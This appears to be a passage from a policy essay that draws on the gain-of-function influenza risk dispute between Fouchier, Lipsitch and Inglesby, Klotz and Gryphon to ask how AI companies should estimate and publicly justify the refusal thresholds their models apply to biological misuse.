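Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the chance of an infection that spreads is about 40 million times Fouchier's. Three of Fouchier's assumptions account for a factor of 100,000 (our arithmetic). He assumed that special equipment and training made infections ten times rarer, that vaccines and drugs cut the amount of virus an infected worker released by a factor of 100, and that quarantine cut transmission by another factor of 100.

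Fouchier had called his estimate conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) said in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that it was the opposite. They called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and said there were no data for the effect of quarantine. They thought the evidence on vaccines and drugs supported a reduction of five to eight times at best. They wrote that using round factors for unknown quantities was inconsistent with the "rules of caution" for hazards with severe consequences. This is Rudner's argument in practice, because they wanted the amount of evidence needed for a safety claim to depend on how bad a mistake could be.

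Other disagreements were about facts. Fouchier pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus and inferred a lower rate for laboratories like his. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that a record of no infections does not show the rate is close to zero. Under a standard statistical rule, the upper limit is three divided by the number of years observed. We calculate that as 0.15% a year, not far below their original 0.2%. They added that many of the workers in the record already had vaccines and treatment, so Fouchier was counting the same protection twice.

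Both sides also made selective use of the concern that results in ferrets might not apply to people. Critics of the research had argued that this made it less useful, and supporters replied that it also made the viruses less dangerous. When Fouchier used the point to argue for a lower risk, Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that it lowered the benefit too. Publishing both the risk and benefit sides of the calculation made such inconsistencies easier to spot.

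Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, argued that the work was unacceptable even with Fouchier's very low infection rate. But he replaced Fouchier's estimate of spread with 10%. Using 0.001%, which is within Fouchier's range, would lower the result from 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year to 0.0014 (our arithmetic). Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that Klotz had given no reason for changing the estimate.

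Klotz's second estimate, in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015), is 16.4 deaths, close to the 14 in his first. But it uses an infection rate 45 times as high and a chance of spread one twenty-fifth as large (our arithmetic), so the similar totals don't confirm the first estimate. Two estimates can have similar totals but differ in almost every input, and readers can see this only if the analyst publishes the inputs.

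Klotz also objected to Gryphon presenting its results as the average number of years between events. With his inputs, one laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 5.6 million years (our arithmetic), which is equivalent to 16.4 expected deaths a year. The two figures describe the same risk, but only the first sounds safe. An AI company could likewise describe Righetti's baseline as 0.15% a year, one epidemic in 667 years or 2,000 deaths a year, and each would leave a different impression.

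### What publication settled

The exchange corrected some errors and produced some concessions. Fouchier accepted that his tenfold safety factor needed more analysis, that vaccines were not available for every strain, and that his precautions could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby's first article gave a minimum of 2 million deaths for a pandemic that infected 24% of seven billion people and killed 1% of those infected, but the correct figure is about 17 million. By our arithmetic, their minimum of 2,000 expected deaths fits the 17 million, so the mistake did not affect their result. Selgelid's paper quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million.

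The official assessment did not resolve the dispute over the size of the risk. Gryphon's report ran to 1,001 pages under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that their firm, Gryphon, could estimate only how much riskier one experiment was than another. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and they found only one source that directly measured human error in biological laboratories. Klotz's estimate of 16.4 deaths therefore depends on Gryphon's guess that three infections had gone unreported. Gryphon also lacked the data to quantify some benefits and described them in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits.

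Ritterson and Casagrande say that the lack of absolute figures left open what level of risk was acceptable and distracted from the policy debate. Better data might have narrowed the argument, but the participants also used different standards. Fouchier compared the risk with that of natural influenza pandemics, which occur about every 30 years. Klotz compared it with what an ethics board would allow in a study of human volunteers. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked whether the work offered more than safer research funded with the same money would. Someone who accepted all of Fouchier's numbers would still have to choose among these standards.

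The government's biosecurity advisers proposed a review process instead of a numerical limit. The working group's draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) found that only a small subset of the research raised serious concern and proposed an extra review of each project in that subset. Reviewers would consider legal, ethical and societal values as well as scientific merit. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the government lifted the funding pause in December 2017, after adopting a review framework. The published numbers did not supply a limit, but they had helped to show which experiments needed review and which data were missing.

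Publication would probably settle less for AI misuse. Laboratory accidents result from equipment and human error, which researchers can study, while the rate of attacks depends on what a few people decide to do. Selgelid considers that rate arguably impossible to estimate and concludes that maximising expected value would be impractical for such decisions. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the risk of deliberate misuse was hard to calculate but thought experts should try anyway. Even without an estimate, officials would be assuming some level of risk when they approved or refused a project.

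### Secret inputs

Publishing the full reasoning behind these estimates could help an attacker, which limits transparency in a way that few other cost-benefit analyses face. Righetti published the three probabilities behind his estimate of the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, but he withheld most of his reasoning, so readers cannot check whether the probabilities are sensible.

Readers can still test whether the secret input affects the decision. In the worked example, refusing remains worthwhile as long as the chance that a release becomes an epidemic is above 7.3%, which is below the 10% at the bottom of Righetti's interval. With his other two probabilities unchanged, refusing is worthwhile for anyone who sees at least an 18% chance that a suitable virus is already known (our arithmetic). Someone confident that none is known would conclude that refusing is not worthwhile, and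 could not find out what Righetti knows. Survey respondents split into two groups on whether such a virus is known, so the secret input could change the decision for some of them.

Fouchier's critics faced the same obstacle. He wrote that his laboratory's security measures "cannot be disclosed in detail for obvious reasons" and referred instead to audits by Erasmus MC and by Dutch and American inspectors. Outsiders can learn from an audit that a laboratory followed appropriate procedures, but they learn little about how much those procedures reduce the risk, which was the number in dispute.

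AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. A full account of what their refusals achieve would reveal which dangerous subjects they handle badly, and the BioTIER team has already withheld the name of one such subject. Several independent reviewers with security clearance could each estimate a sensitive input and publish only their figures and the range of disagreement. Outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers, but not the company or a single analyst. A company cannot cite security as a reason to hide its value judgments, because knowing the monetary value it assigns to a death or the weight it gives to future generations would not help anyone plan an attack.

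### Who may set the values

Companies set the values now, largely by default. They know their models best and can change a threshold within days, but they also profit from releasing models and bear little of the harm from an epidemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that people without a personal stake should direct a risk assessment. Fouchier, who disclosed his own interest in the research, showed that an expert can be sincere and well informed and still resolve each doubtful point in the same direction. His critics were not neutral either, since they had already concluded that the risks of the flu experiments outweighed the benefits.

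*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause their experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year and then ended it themselves, after three of the leading researchers judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Researchers who govern themselves this way can respond quickly to public concern, but they also decide when the restrictions end.

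To give its values some legitimacy, a company would at least need to publish them before it knows how its next model scores, explain any later change, and let people with no financial interest review the result. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) were still asking the government for something similar years after the dispute. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, they wanted it to publish its reviews of dangerous experiments in advance, so the framework that ended the funding pause had evidently not made the decisions as open as they had hoped.

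A regulator has a better claim to choose values for the public if a legislature has given it the power, it explains its decisions, and people can challenge them in court. But the activity may fall outside its authority. National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a summary of a symposium held during the dispute, notes that existing law did not really cover research without federal funding, such as work sponsored by industry. The NSABB working group wanted oversight to apply regardless of who funded the research. Most leading AI models likewise come from private companies. A regulator's values can also change with the government, as the recent reversals on the value of a child's life and on pricing the benefits of cleaner air show. Supporters would call that democratic control, though it makes a refusal threshold less predictable.

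Selgelid goes further and argues that policy should reflect citizens' values, including how much risk they are willing to take. He quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who called it unethical to put the public at risk and then consult only scientists. Public deliberation could supply judgments that expert surveys cannot, such as how much worse a billion deaths at once would be than the same expected number spread over many smaller events. Participants could make that judgment without seeing the sensitive biology. The deliberation would need a representative group, enough time, clear information, and a commitment from someone in power to act on the result or explain why not.

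It would be sensible for the public or its representatives to decide what monetary value to put on a death, how to treat future generations and how cautious to be. Independent experts would estimate the probabilities, and companies would provide data on what their models' refusals block. These roles can't be fully separated, because experts need to know how cautious to be before they can settle doubtful evidence, a problem known as inductive risk. The public or its representatives could tell them, for example by asking for both a best estimate and one with only a 10% chance of being too low.

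No single country's public can speak for everyone an epidemic would threaten, so Selgelid makes consultation and negotiation with other countries one of his principles. Citizens of a rich country with several AI companies and good hospitals might accept more risk for faster research than people elsewhere would, and the epidemic would reach both groups.
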